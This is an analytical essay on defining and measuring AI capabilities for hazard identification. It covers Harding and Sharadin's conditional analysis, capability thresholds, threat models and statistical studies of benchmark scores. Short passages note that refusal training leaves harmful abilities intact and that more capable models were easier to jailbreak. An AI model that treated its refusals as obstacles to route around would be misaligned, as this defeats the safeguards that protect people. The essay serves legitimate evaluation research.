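Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, an examiner must first decide what would count as doing it. The examiner could hand Kevin some vases and compare his verdicts with what is already known about them, or ask him to list the features that distinguish forgeries. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an "operationalisation construct", which specifies the individual queries, in this case vases, and a success condition for each. If the examiner brought only Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's success would be little evidence that he could judge Ming vases, unless the two kinds were similar enough.

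A benchmark turns one such choice into a fixed set of questions and a score. Harding and Sharadin do not define capabilities by benchmarks, because most capabilities have none and some may never have a good one. One reason they give, which applies directly to hazards, is that even training a model that might have the capability could be dangerous, as with synthesising new pathogens.

The examiner also has to settle the background conditions, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. A language model has many background conditions because Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly. For them, the model is the trained mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Everything else is a background condition, including the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the prompt, content filters and any program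 connected to the model.

### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin want a definition of capability to meet three requirements.

A single success may be a lucky guess, so having a capability requires some reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model could give, but it has almost no interesting abilities. How much reliability an evaluator should demand depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a model showing the capability in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

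Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person does on a given occasion. An expert may perform worse in dim light without losing any expertise. Similarly, a model's answers can improve with a better prompt while its parameters stay the same, so a definition of capability should allow for capabilities that a particular test fails to bring out.

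**Non-coincidence.** Kevin might have memorised which of these vases are forgeries. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be shabbier. Language models do similar things. BERT, an early Google model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using three rules of thumb. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote so that these rules would give wrong answers.

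### The orthodox analysis

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with a simple definition, which they call the orthodox analysis. On this definition, a model is able to X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries. Because the definition requires many successes, a lucky one does not count as an ability. It also allows for poor performance, because a model that fails under one prompt may still succeed under another.

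The orthodox analysis does not deal with coincidence. Someone who has memorised every vase in a forgery test will succeed reliably, and the analysis credits them with detecting forgeries when they are only recognising vases. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without adding the two numbers.

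The orthodox analysis faces this problem for more than one question, even though the same prompt would fail for 24 and 34. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure for turning queries into inputs as a prompting strategy, so an evaluator's strategy could be to write the correct total into each prompt and tell the model to repeat it. The model would then get every sum right under a single set of background conditions, and the orthodox analysis would count it as able to add.

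### The conditional analysis

The alternative adapts the philosopher G. E. Moore's early twentieth-century idea that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model is able to X if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the queries, its output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X. They call being directed at X "trying" for convenience, but the analysis doesn't depend on whether a model really tries.

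One proposed behavioural test counts an output as an attempt at X if it changes when someone makes a relevant change to the input and stays the same when someone makes an irrelevant one. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and replacing "+" with "plus" is an irrelevant one. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57, a model that is following that instruction will still answer 57 after the relevant change, so its answer was not an attempt at addition. To detect this, the evaluator must change the sum without changing the 57 in the instruction. If the prompting strategy updates both, the output will change and will wrongly appear to be an attempt at addition.

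Harding and Sharadin do not think this test will always work. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. Behaviour also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs for every input, so an evaluator may have to examine the computation inside the model.

### Finding a flaw or remembering one

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a mistake in a short program or only recalls mistakes already published. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would go roughly as follows.

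1. The evaluator takes 60 programs from a public collection of exercises, each with one known mistake, such as a loop that runs once too often. The model succeeds if it identifies the faulty line and explains what is wrong.
2. The evaluator picks several sets of background conditions. One prompt simply asks for the mistake, and another asks the model to work through the program line by line.
3. The model answers for all 60 programs under each set of conditions.
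4. The evaluator discards the answers that were not attempts to find a mistake. To identify them, the evaluator makes altered copies of each program. Some have the loop repaired and a different mistake elsewhere, which is a relevant change. Others have new variable names and reworded comments, which is an irrelevant one. A model reciting a published solution may go on blaming the loop after the repair, or may fail once the names are unfamiliar.
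5. The evaluator calculates the success rate among the answers that remain. If it is high enough under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

Suppose the model gets 50 of the 60 right (83%) with the line-by-line prompt. The altered copies suggest that 24 of its answers came from memory, and 23 of those were correct. Without them, the model got 27 of 36 right (75%). The model can probably find mistakes, though less well than its raw score suggests.

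The fourth step can also overstate a model's capability. A model that cannot follow a difficult program may answer that it found no mistake, and it will probably give the same answer after the evaluator puts in a different mistake. Because the answer doesn't change when the mistake does, the evaluator discards it as a non-attempt, even though the model failed. If this happens with every difficult program, a model that spots only the easiest mistakes could score close to 100%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of discarded answers along with the success rate.

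An analyst looking for hazards also has a reason to keep the remembered answers. Organisations often run old software with published flaws they haven't fixed, so a model that only recalls those flaws could still help an intruder. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a setting. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that only receives vases he has already seen. The analyst should therefore list recalling published flaws separately from finding new ones, especially because the remedies differ. A software owner can fix a published flaw before anyone asks a model about it.

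### Refusals and filters

Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly leaves its abilities intact and makes it attempt harmful tasks less often. A refusal is not an attempt, so it should not count as a failure at the task. This reasoning supports OpenAI's practice of testing versions that rarely refuse.

A content filter blocks a model's output after the model has produced it. If a filter worked perfectly, the product would lack the harmful ability, but Harding and Sharadin would say that the model inside still had it. The distinction matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

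The conditional analysis faces a problem if refusal training ever works perfectly. If no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arises for human abilities, and Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing a solution from that debate, which is to require that the model also have some practically available action that would lead to X. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as the action. Availability is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluator still has to decide how unlikely an action must be before the model counts as lacking the ability.

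### How wide the background conditions may be

Both analyses begin with "there exists some set of background conditions", so whether a model has a capability depends on which conditions an evaluator may try. If any tool is allowed, an evaluator could connect a weak model to a program that scans code for mistakes and tell the model to pass on the scanner's report. The model's answers would change when the mistake changed and stay the same when the variable names changed, so they would count as attempts. The test that exposed the planted 57 would not detect the scanner. For almost any task, someone could connect a suitable tool or train the model on suitable examples, so nearly every general-purpose model would have nearly every capability, and the list of hazards would be much the same for every model.

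The opposite choice is to vary only what a user types into a chat window. Few models would then count as able to run a program or work for hours on one project, even though customers connect them to tools and have them do both.

Harding and Sharadin answer that further training produces a new model with its own capabilities, and so does especially complex scaffolding, such as software that chains together many calls to a language model. They also propose a "fixed point" rule, under which it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it constant across all their tests.

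This keeps the orthodox and conditional analyses from implying that a model has every capability someone could train into it. It also helps explain some cases where one evaluator reports that a model can find flaws and another reports that it can't, since they may have tested two different systems under the same name. But it leaves open how complex scaffolding must be to make a new model, and a single code scanner is fairly simple. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. Under their rule, if every evaluator started giving models a tool for running code, the tool would become part of the model even if no developer changed a parameter.

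For hazard identification, counting a modified model as a new model mostly shifts the question from what the original can do to what models built from it could do. The hazard is no smaller, and a developer needs to assess it before releasing the original's weights, because the release lets other people build many such models.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, avoid choosing one width by giving separate names to three.

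| Term | What the system may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual capability | The affordances it has now | A model without internet access cannot browse the web |
| Reachable capability | Those, and any it could obtain for itself from its present position | A model that cannot add six-digit numbers finds a calculator online |
| Absolute capability | Any hypothetical affordances | A chatbot in storage can still converse, though nobody has loaded it |

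The middle category is particularly useful for identifying hazards, because it includes what a system could do with tools that nobody deliberately gave it. Absolute capability has the same problem as unlimited background conditions, since the hypothetical affordances could include the code scanner.

Sharkey and colleagues also draw the boundary differently, treating standing instructions and databases that a model consults as parts of an AI system. In one of their examples, a model has no offensive cyber capability itself, but the system acquires one when its standing instructions include the manual for offensive software. Harding and Sharadin treat those instructions as a background condition, so if the model reliably succeeds with the manual, it had the capability all along. A change of instructions may therefore call for a new audit on Sharkey and colleagues' approach, whereas on Harding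 and Sharadin's, the evaluators should have considered the manual in their first evaluation.

### Averages and budgets

Machine-learning researchers have since proposed definitions that restrict the conditions in other ways. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Suppose a model finds 90% of mistakes with one prompt and 5% with each of 99 others. Its average is (90 + 99 × 5) ÷ 100, or about 6%. The model might well lack the capability under this definition, but it has the capability under Harding and Sharadin's if the one good prompt produces genuine attempts. The average is a better guide to what an ordinary customer will experience. The existence of one good prompt matters more for assessing misuse, because someone planning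 misuse can search for the best prompt and use it every time.

The other restriction is a limit on computing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the probability of solving it within that limit is above a chosen lower bound, which excludes lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin suggest something similar about fine-tuning. If a model succeeds after a little further training, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and the computing power needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

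A budget is probably the best solution for an analyst, because it replaces an argument about what counts as part of the model with a figure that other people can check. The analyst could record that the bug-finding model finds mistakes in unfamiliar programs of up to 500 lines, using a tool that runs code and at most ten dollars of computing per program. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the right amount depends on who might use the model.

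### What a user can do with a model

Framework thresholds based on uplift have the form "U is able to X using M", where U is a user. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this from "M is able to X", because inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it on its own. They leave the analysis of user abilities to another paper, and the relation between the two kinds of ability to future work. Their definition therefore doesn't cover many of the thresholds that companies use.

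An account that defines a capability by whether a model succeeds at X when it tries would not be easy to extend to cases where a user does X with the model's help. Suppose a model correctly explains how to adjust a bicycle's gears. A beginner may still fail because he misreads the instructions or turns the wrong screw. A mechanic could succeed even with advice that is half wrong, because she notices the errors. In both cases the user does the trying and may never ask the model to do the whole job, so an evaluator cannot simply check whether the model's outputs are attempts at X. The user's skill and patience also become background conditions, and these are much harder to vary than prompts.

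A claim of this form can also be true without any uplift, as with the mechanic, who could adjust the gears without help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dangerous-capability testing as asking what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. That question combines user ability and model ability, which need different tests.

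### Safety as a property of the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The attachment makes it malicious, and the model that wrote the email has no access to the attachment. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model never helped with phishing would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

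They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about general biology, and the hard parts of making a weapon include obtaining materials and growing cells without killing them. They make exceptions only for outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

Safety engineers would recognise this position. Feakins and colleagues explain that a safety case, the structured argument engineers in industries such as nuclear power make that a system is safe, applies to a given use in a given operating environment. They criticise AI developers for arguing that a system is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour in it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that surviving test flights is only part of the evidence.

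I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about safety, but it doesn't follow that capabilities are useless for finding hazards.

Capability matters even though context is important too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning when AI systems become able to automate a complex cyberattack, so that defenders can prepare, and such a warning is a claim about capability. In March 2024, they judged that openly released models added little risk by automating the search for software vulnerabilities. Such a judgement can go out of date when the models improve, even if nothing else about the setting changes.

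Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His point is about remedies. In the phishing example, an email scanner is a better defence than a model that won't write emails, but the scanner's designers would still want to know how convincing a model's emails have become.

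### What a failure proves

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, worry more about evaluators who underrate models. They describe two mistakes. The first is to overlook incidental obstacles that stop a model from showing a competence it has. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different answers. The second is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because it isn't the human way.

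Anyone applying the non-coincidence requirement risks making the second mistake. An evaluator who finds that a model uses an odd shortcut to detect faulty programs may conclude that it can't really detect them. Harding and Sharadin are less strict. They would accept that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase. Their test is whether the method still works on new cases. Someone misusing the model would apply the same test, since they wouldn't care whether it understands a program the way a programmer does.

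Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, a model lacks an ability if no set of background conditions brings it out, but evaluators can try only some of those conditions. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem when it calls its test results lower bounds. A negative result therefore needs a record of what the evaluators tried and how much effort they spent. Readers can judge the result better if evaluators write "We tested 40 prompts over two weeks" than if they write only "the model does not have the capability."

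### Capability as a proxy for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, defend capability thresholds on practical grounds. They argue that a company would ideally decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate whether each model exceeds it, as other industries do. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But estimates of risk from AI are still far too unreliable for this. Capabilities are easier to evaluate, and they track risk better than the computing power used in training does, so for now companies should base their decisions mainly on capabilities.

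Koessler and colleagues would still use risk to choose the thresholds. A company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a major theft of medical records by more than one percentage point. It would then map the ways such a theft could happen and estimate the level of skill at finding vulnerabilities that would push the added risk past that limit. Its evaluators could test each new model for that level of skill without estimating the risk again.

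Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. If clinics start repairing their software faster, the same capability carries less risk, and the company should move its threshold. They also observe that companies seem to focus more on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm than on how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict. Even so, model providers still commonly use capability as a proxy, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

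A proxy can be useful without a theory of what it is. Insurers charge young drivers more because age correlates with accidents, and they don't need to know what makes a driver careless. But unlike a driver's age, a model's score depends on the prompts and tools the evaluator chose. If two companies test the same model with different budgets, one may find it above a threshold and the other below. The proxy defence therefore lets a company avoid saying what kind of thing a capability is, but the company must still decide how wide the background conditions should be.

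### Whether threat models avoid the problem

An analyst who starts from a harm still has to make claims about capabilities. In the clinic example, saying that a model helps the thief get into the network means that the model can find a way in, or that the thief can find one using it. Every step contains a claim like this, and someone has to name the ability and choose a test for it.

Starting from a harm does make those claims more precise. "Some set of background conditions" becomes some set that this thief could bring about with the money, skill and software he has in the threat model, which could include a free code scanner but not a training run costing millions. How reliable the model has to be also depends on the threat model. A thief who can move on to another clinic after each failure needs much less reliability than one who has only one chance at one target. The threat model is a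 better basis for drawing the line than evaluators' habits.

Measuring a single step brings a new complication, because the result depends on what the model receives from the steps before. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability in a way that makes this explicit:

Cap(X; a) = P(the model succeeds at X, given that its prerequisites are in state *a*)

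An evaluator can supply the prerequisites correctly, supply false ones, or supply nothing and leave the model to manage by itself. Suppose a model gets into a practice network 30% of the time, locates the right file 90% of the time once inside, and can never locate it from outside. Its score for locating the file is 90% when the evaluator provides access, and 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% when the evaluator provides nothing. Both scores are correct, but the 90% applies to a thief who already has a stolen password, and the 27% to a thief who relies on the model throughout.

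The analyst can use the threat model to choose a score, but only for the thief it describes. Koessler and colleagues warn that a complete set of threat models is extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. An analyst who does this will know which score to use for those scenarios but not for others, so a list of capabilities is still useful.

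The analyst also needs to know whether models' skills at the different steps tend to improve together, and cannot learn this from the threat model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance at each of four independent steps, so it completes all four about 6% of the time. If a new version improves to 80% at every step, it completes all four about 41% of the time. If it improves to 80% at only one step, it completes all four 10% of the time.

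## Benchmark statistics: whether skills separate and when they appear

Researchers study whether models' skills improve together by comparing many models' scores on many tests.

Other developers, like Google DeepMind, rely partly on correlations between skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. They prefer tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, so that they can infer how a model would do in high-risk fields without testing each one exhaustively. The Forum acknowledges that such tests can miss an improvement in a narrow field.

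### Two tests, one dimension

Suppose an analyst tests 50 models on debugging and on finding vulnerabilities, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. If the correlation were 1, a straight-line formula would predict one score exactly from the other, and if it were 0, no such formula would help.

The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the models' scores differ. The total variance across the two tests is therefore 2.

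On a chart with debugging scores (x) along the bottom and vulnerability scores (y) up the side, the models form a long, thin cloud around the diagonal. The analyst can replace x and y with two new scores: (x + y)/√2, a model's position along the diagonal, and (x − y)/√2, its distance to one side of it. The new scores have these variances:

- along the diagonal: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9
- across the diagonal: (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1

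The first new score accounts for 1.9 ÷ 2 = 95% of the variance, so the analyst could describe each model by that one number and lose only 5% of the variation between models.

Statisticians call this method principal component analysis and the first new score the first principal component. If every pair among p tests has correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. For twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, the share is 81%. Reporting a large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate highly on average.

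Factor analysis adds an assumption, which is that each score has a part that comes from shared factors and a part specific to the test:

score = (loading × factor) + specific part

The loading measures how strongly a test reflects the factor. In the example, a single factor with a loading of √0.9 (about 0.95) on both tests would produce the correlation of 0.9. The specific part covers things like an unusual answer format. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis does not model this part separately, so the estimate of capability includes a test's quirks. Researchers call a factor a general factor when every test has a substantial loading on it.

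The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, compares the real data with tables of random numbers of the same size. The analyst keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the matching factor usually does in the random tables.

### Why the axes can turn

With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can fit the same scores equally well. In this invented example, two tests cover software and two cover biology.

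| Test | General skill | Software rather than biology | Software skill | Biology skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Virology questions | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The first two columns of numbers describe models as having a general skill and a leaning towards one field. The last two describe them as having a software skill and a biology skill. Under either description, the analyst finds the implied correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For debugging and virology, the first description gives 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.48. The second gives 0.85 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.85, which is also 0.48 after rounding. The two descriptions also imply matching correlations for every other pair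 of tests.

The second description is the first with both axes turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would fit the correlations just as well. If L is the table of loadings and R is a rotation, the rotated loadings are LR. The correlations depend on (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LRRᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix.

Researchers choose an angle by convention. In principal component analysis, the first axis must account for as much variance as possible, which produces a general first component whenever the tests all correlate positively. Factor analysts usually rotate the axes until each test loads mainly on one factor, and they may let the factors correlate. These rules make results easier to read, but they are not evidence that a model contains a part corresponding to each axis. The scores in the table would support either a hazard list with one entry for technical skill or a list with separate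 entries for software and biology.

### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed results from HELM, a public collection of test scores, and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, based partly on task labels assigned by a cognitive scientist on the team. The tasks did not always group as their labels suggested, and TruthfulQA, labelled as a test of knowledge, grouped with mathematics.

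Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, provided that study's best evidence for separate skills. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models, though a second method gave similar factors.

Later studies mostly reported one dominant dimension. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) tried to group tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but their model fit acceptably only after they added a general factor on which every test loaded. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three components explained about 97%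 of the variance in their data and interpreted them as general, reasoning and programming capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a first component as a general capability score and checked how closely safety test scores correlated with it.

Four studies from 2026 used newer models or different tests. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) used scores taken from a public leaderboard in July, including scores on tests of paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard's operator. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a small set of well-known benchmarks, and *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks from human psychology.

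| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
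| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | A battery of cognitive tasks | 39% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The 33% at the top conflicts with the other figures less than it seems. Rotation spreads variance more evenly among factors, so the largest factor's share shrinks. The tasks in that study had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, an unrotated first component would have explained at least 58% of the variance.

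The low figure from *CogBattery* is more informative, because it shows how much the result depends on the choice of tests. Its full set of scores had two dimensions, but a smaller set of twelve main scores had one. Similarly, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, five benchmarks gave the highest share in the table, but a programming test from that set had almost no correlation (0.04) with a harder knowledge test from outside it. Some of that study's pairwise figures rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 figure could easily change with more data.

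### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Most of these studies provide little direct evidence about hazards. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, for example, is devoted to cyber attacks or weapons-related biology. Ren and colleagues, however, used WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. Across chat models, the rank correlation between accuracy on these questions and general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (They published these figures with minus signs because they counted lower accuracy as safer.) The correlation for a graduate-level science test was 0.78.

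Hazardous knowledge therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary science knowledge did. This supports using a general score to decide which models need closer testing. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) correlated negatively with general capability, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to jailbreak. A developer cannot infer how well a model's safeguards work from how capable the model is.

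Even with a correlation of 0.86, a model's cyber score can differ substantially from what its general capability predicts. If it were an ordinary correlation, general capability would explain 0.86² = 74% of the variance in cyber scores. The remaining 26% corresponds to a typical prediction error of about half a standard deviation, so a model with average general capability could easily rank well above average on the cyber questions. The questions also test knowledge, which may be a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network or help a novice in a laboratory.

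### One number for general capability

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even when they have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

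score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D changes no predicted score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and write that it obviously cannot capture everything models can do. Its prediction errors show some of what it leaves out. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

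Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general dimension. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was near the limit of what random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second component did well at carrying out tasks on a computer but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities. If so, a company's training priorities can produce a statistical dimension, which could disappear when those priorities change.

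Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for some fields, including one for cyber that uses benchmarks outside the general index. An evaluator can compare a model's cyber index with its general one to see whether the model is unusually good at cyber tasks for its overall level. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

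Zhu measured how much information a single index loses. Under a rule he had fixed in advance, the four tests of professional and tool-using work did not form a separate factor. He then withheld each of these tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single index explained 77% of the variance in the withheld scores, and three factors explained 81%. With the best-fitting prediction method, this small improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. With another family of methods, which fitted less well, the single index predicted better. A set of tests can therefore fail to qualify as a separate capability by one reasonable standard even though its scores contain useful detail that a general index loses.

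### A shared cause can produce a general factor

Two skills can correlate across models because models differ greatly in how much computing power and data went into them, so the correlation doesn't show that removing one skill would remove the other. Similarly, towns with more bakeries tend to have more dentists because larger towns have more of both.

Suppose ten skills depend on separate mechanisms inside a model, but each improves with the scale of training. If scale accounts for 80% of the variance in each skill, and the remaining variance is unrelated across skills, any two skills will correlate at 0.8. The first component will then carry (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82% of the variance, about as much as in the studies above. An analyst would therefore expect those results whether models had one underlying ability or ten unconnected ones that developers improved together.

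Epoch AI calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, developers can raise only one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. In the contingent case, each ability takes its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that are good at many things. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The difference matters for hazard identification because evaluators could foresee most hazards from a general score in the deep case, whereas in the contingent case a company could buy a large set of hacking exercises and raise its model's cyber skill but little else.

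Researchers can control statistically for some shared causes. Kearns studied 19 kinds of reasoning task and found that their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he controlled for models' parameter counts. Some of the remaining correlation could come from other shared causes, such as better training data. Zhu controlled for release date instead, since companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, and found that the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 models, however, the statistical uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall.

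The range of models in a sample affects correlations for similar reasons. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautioned that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Suppose each test score is the sum of general capability, with a variance of 4 across all models, and a skill specific to that test, with a variance of 1. Two tests will then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models released in the same few months, general capability might have a variance of only 1, and the correlation would fall to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A developer deciding whether to retest an updated model is comparing two similar versions, so the correlations in most published studies probably overstate how reliable a general test is for this purpose.

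The scoring scale can also change the number of factors. Kearns found one dominant factor in the raw scores, but it split into two large factors and a smaller one when he applied a logit transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of a scale. The split appeared whether or not he also included model size. The same kind of transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 92%. A claim that models have exactly one capability, or exactly three, deserves little weight if it depends on a choice like this.

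*General scales unlock AI evaluation* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, avoids part of the problem because it does not extract factors from a population of models. The researchers rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, each measuring a demand such as a type of knowledge or reasoning, and then profiled 15 models by the level of demand each could handle. Adding another model does not change what the scales mean. People still chose the 18 scales, so the profiles cannot settle how many capabilities there are, but other researchers can inspect and criticise the definitions.

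To find out whether two skills share a mechanism, researchers have to experiment on the models themselves, changing one skill and measuring the effect on the other.

### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

Statistical analysis cannot make up for a badly chosen test. Kearns sets out two checks that psychologists use for construct validity. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz. If a mathematics test correlates equally well with tests of every other subject, a high score is evidence of general test performance rather than of mathematical reasoning in particular. The second check is hard to pass when benchmarks in general correlate so strongly. Epoch AI found that the median correlation between benchmarks in the same category differed by only about 0.1 from the median between benchmarks in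 different categories.

Many benchmark developers have offered no such evidence. For *Measuring what matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts systematically review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Zhu reports that they found some evidence of construct validity, however weak, for 53.4% of the benchmarks, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models for 16.0%.

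Both omissions affect decisions about hazards. If a model scores 62% on a cyber benchmark and its predecessor scored 58%, an evaluator needs to know whether the difference could be chance and whether the questions have much to do with attacking real systems. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators use "indicators and benchmarks" to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities, so the same omissions could also affect legal classifications.

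### Sudden jumps

The same scores are also evidence about when a capability appears. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example that Kearns recounts, models made almost no progress on a type of arithmetic problem until training used about 10²² operations, and then accuracy rose suddenly. If dangerous skills behave like this, a developer could test one model, find nothing, and train a slightly larger one that has the skill.

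Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score a test can create a sudden jump in scores. Many of these jumps came from tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by their closeness to the right one, progress looked much smoother.

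For example, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success at one step does not affect the next. Its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
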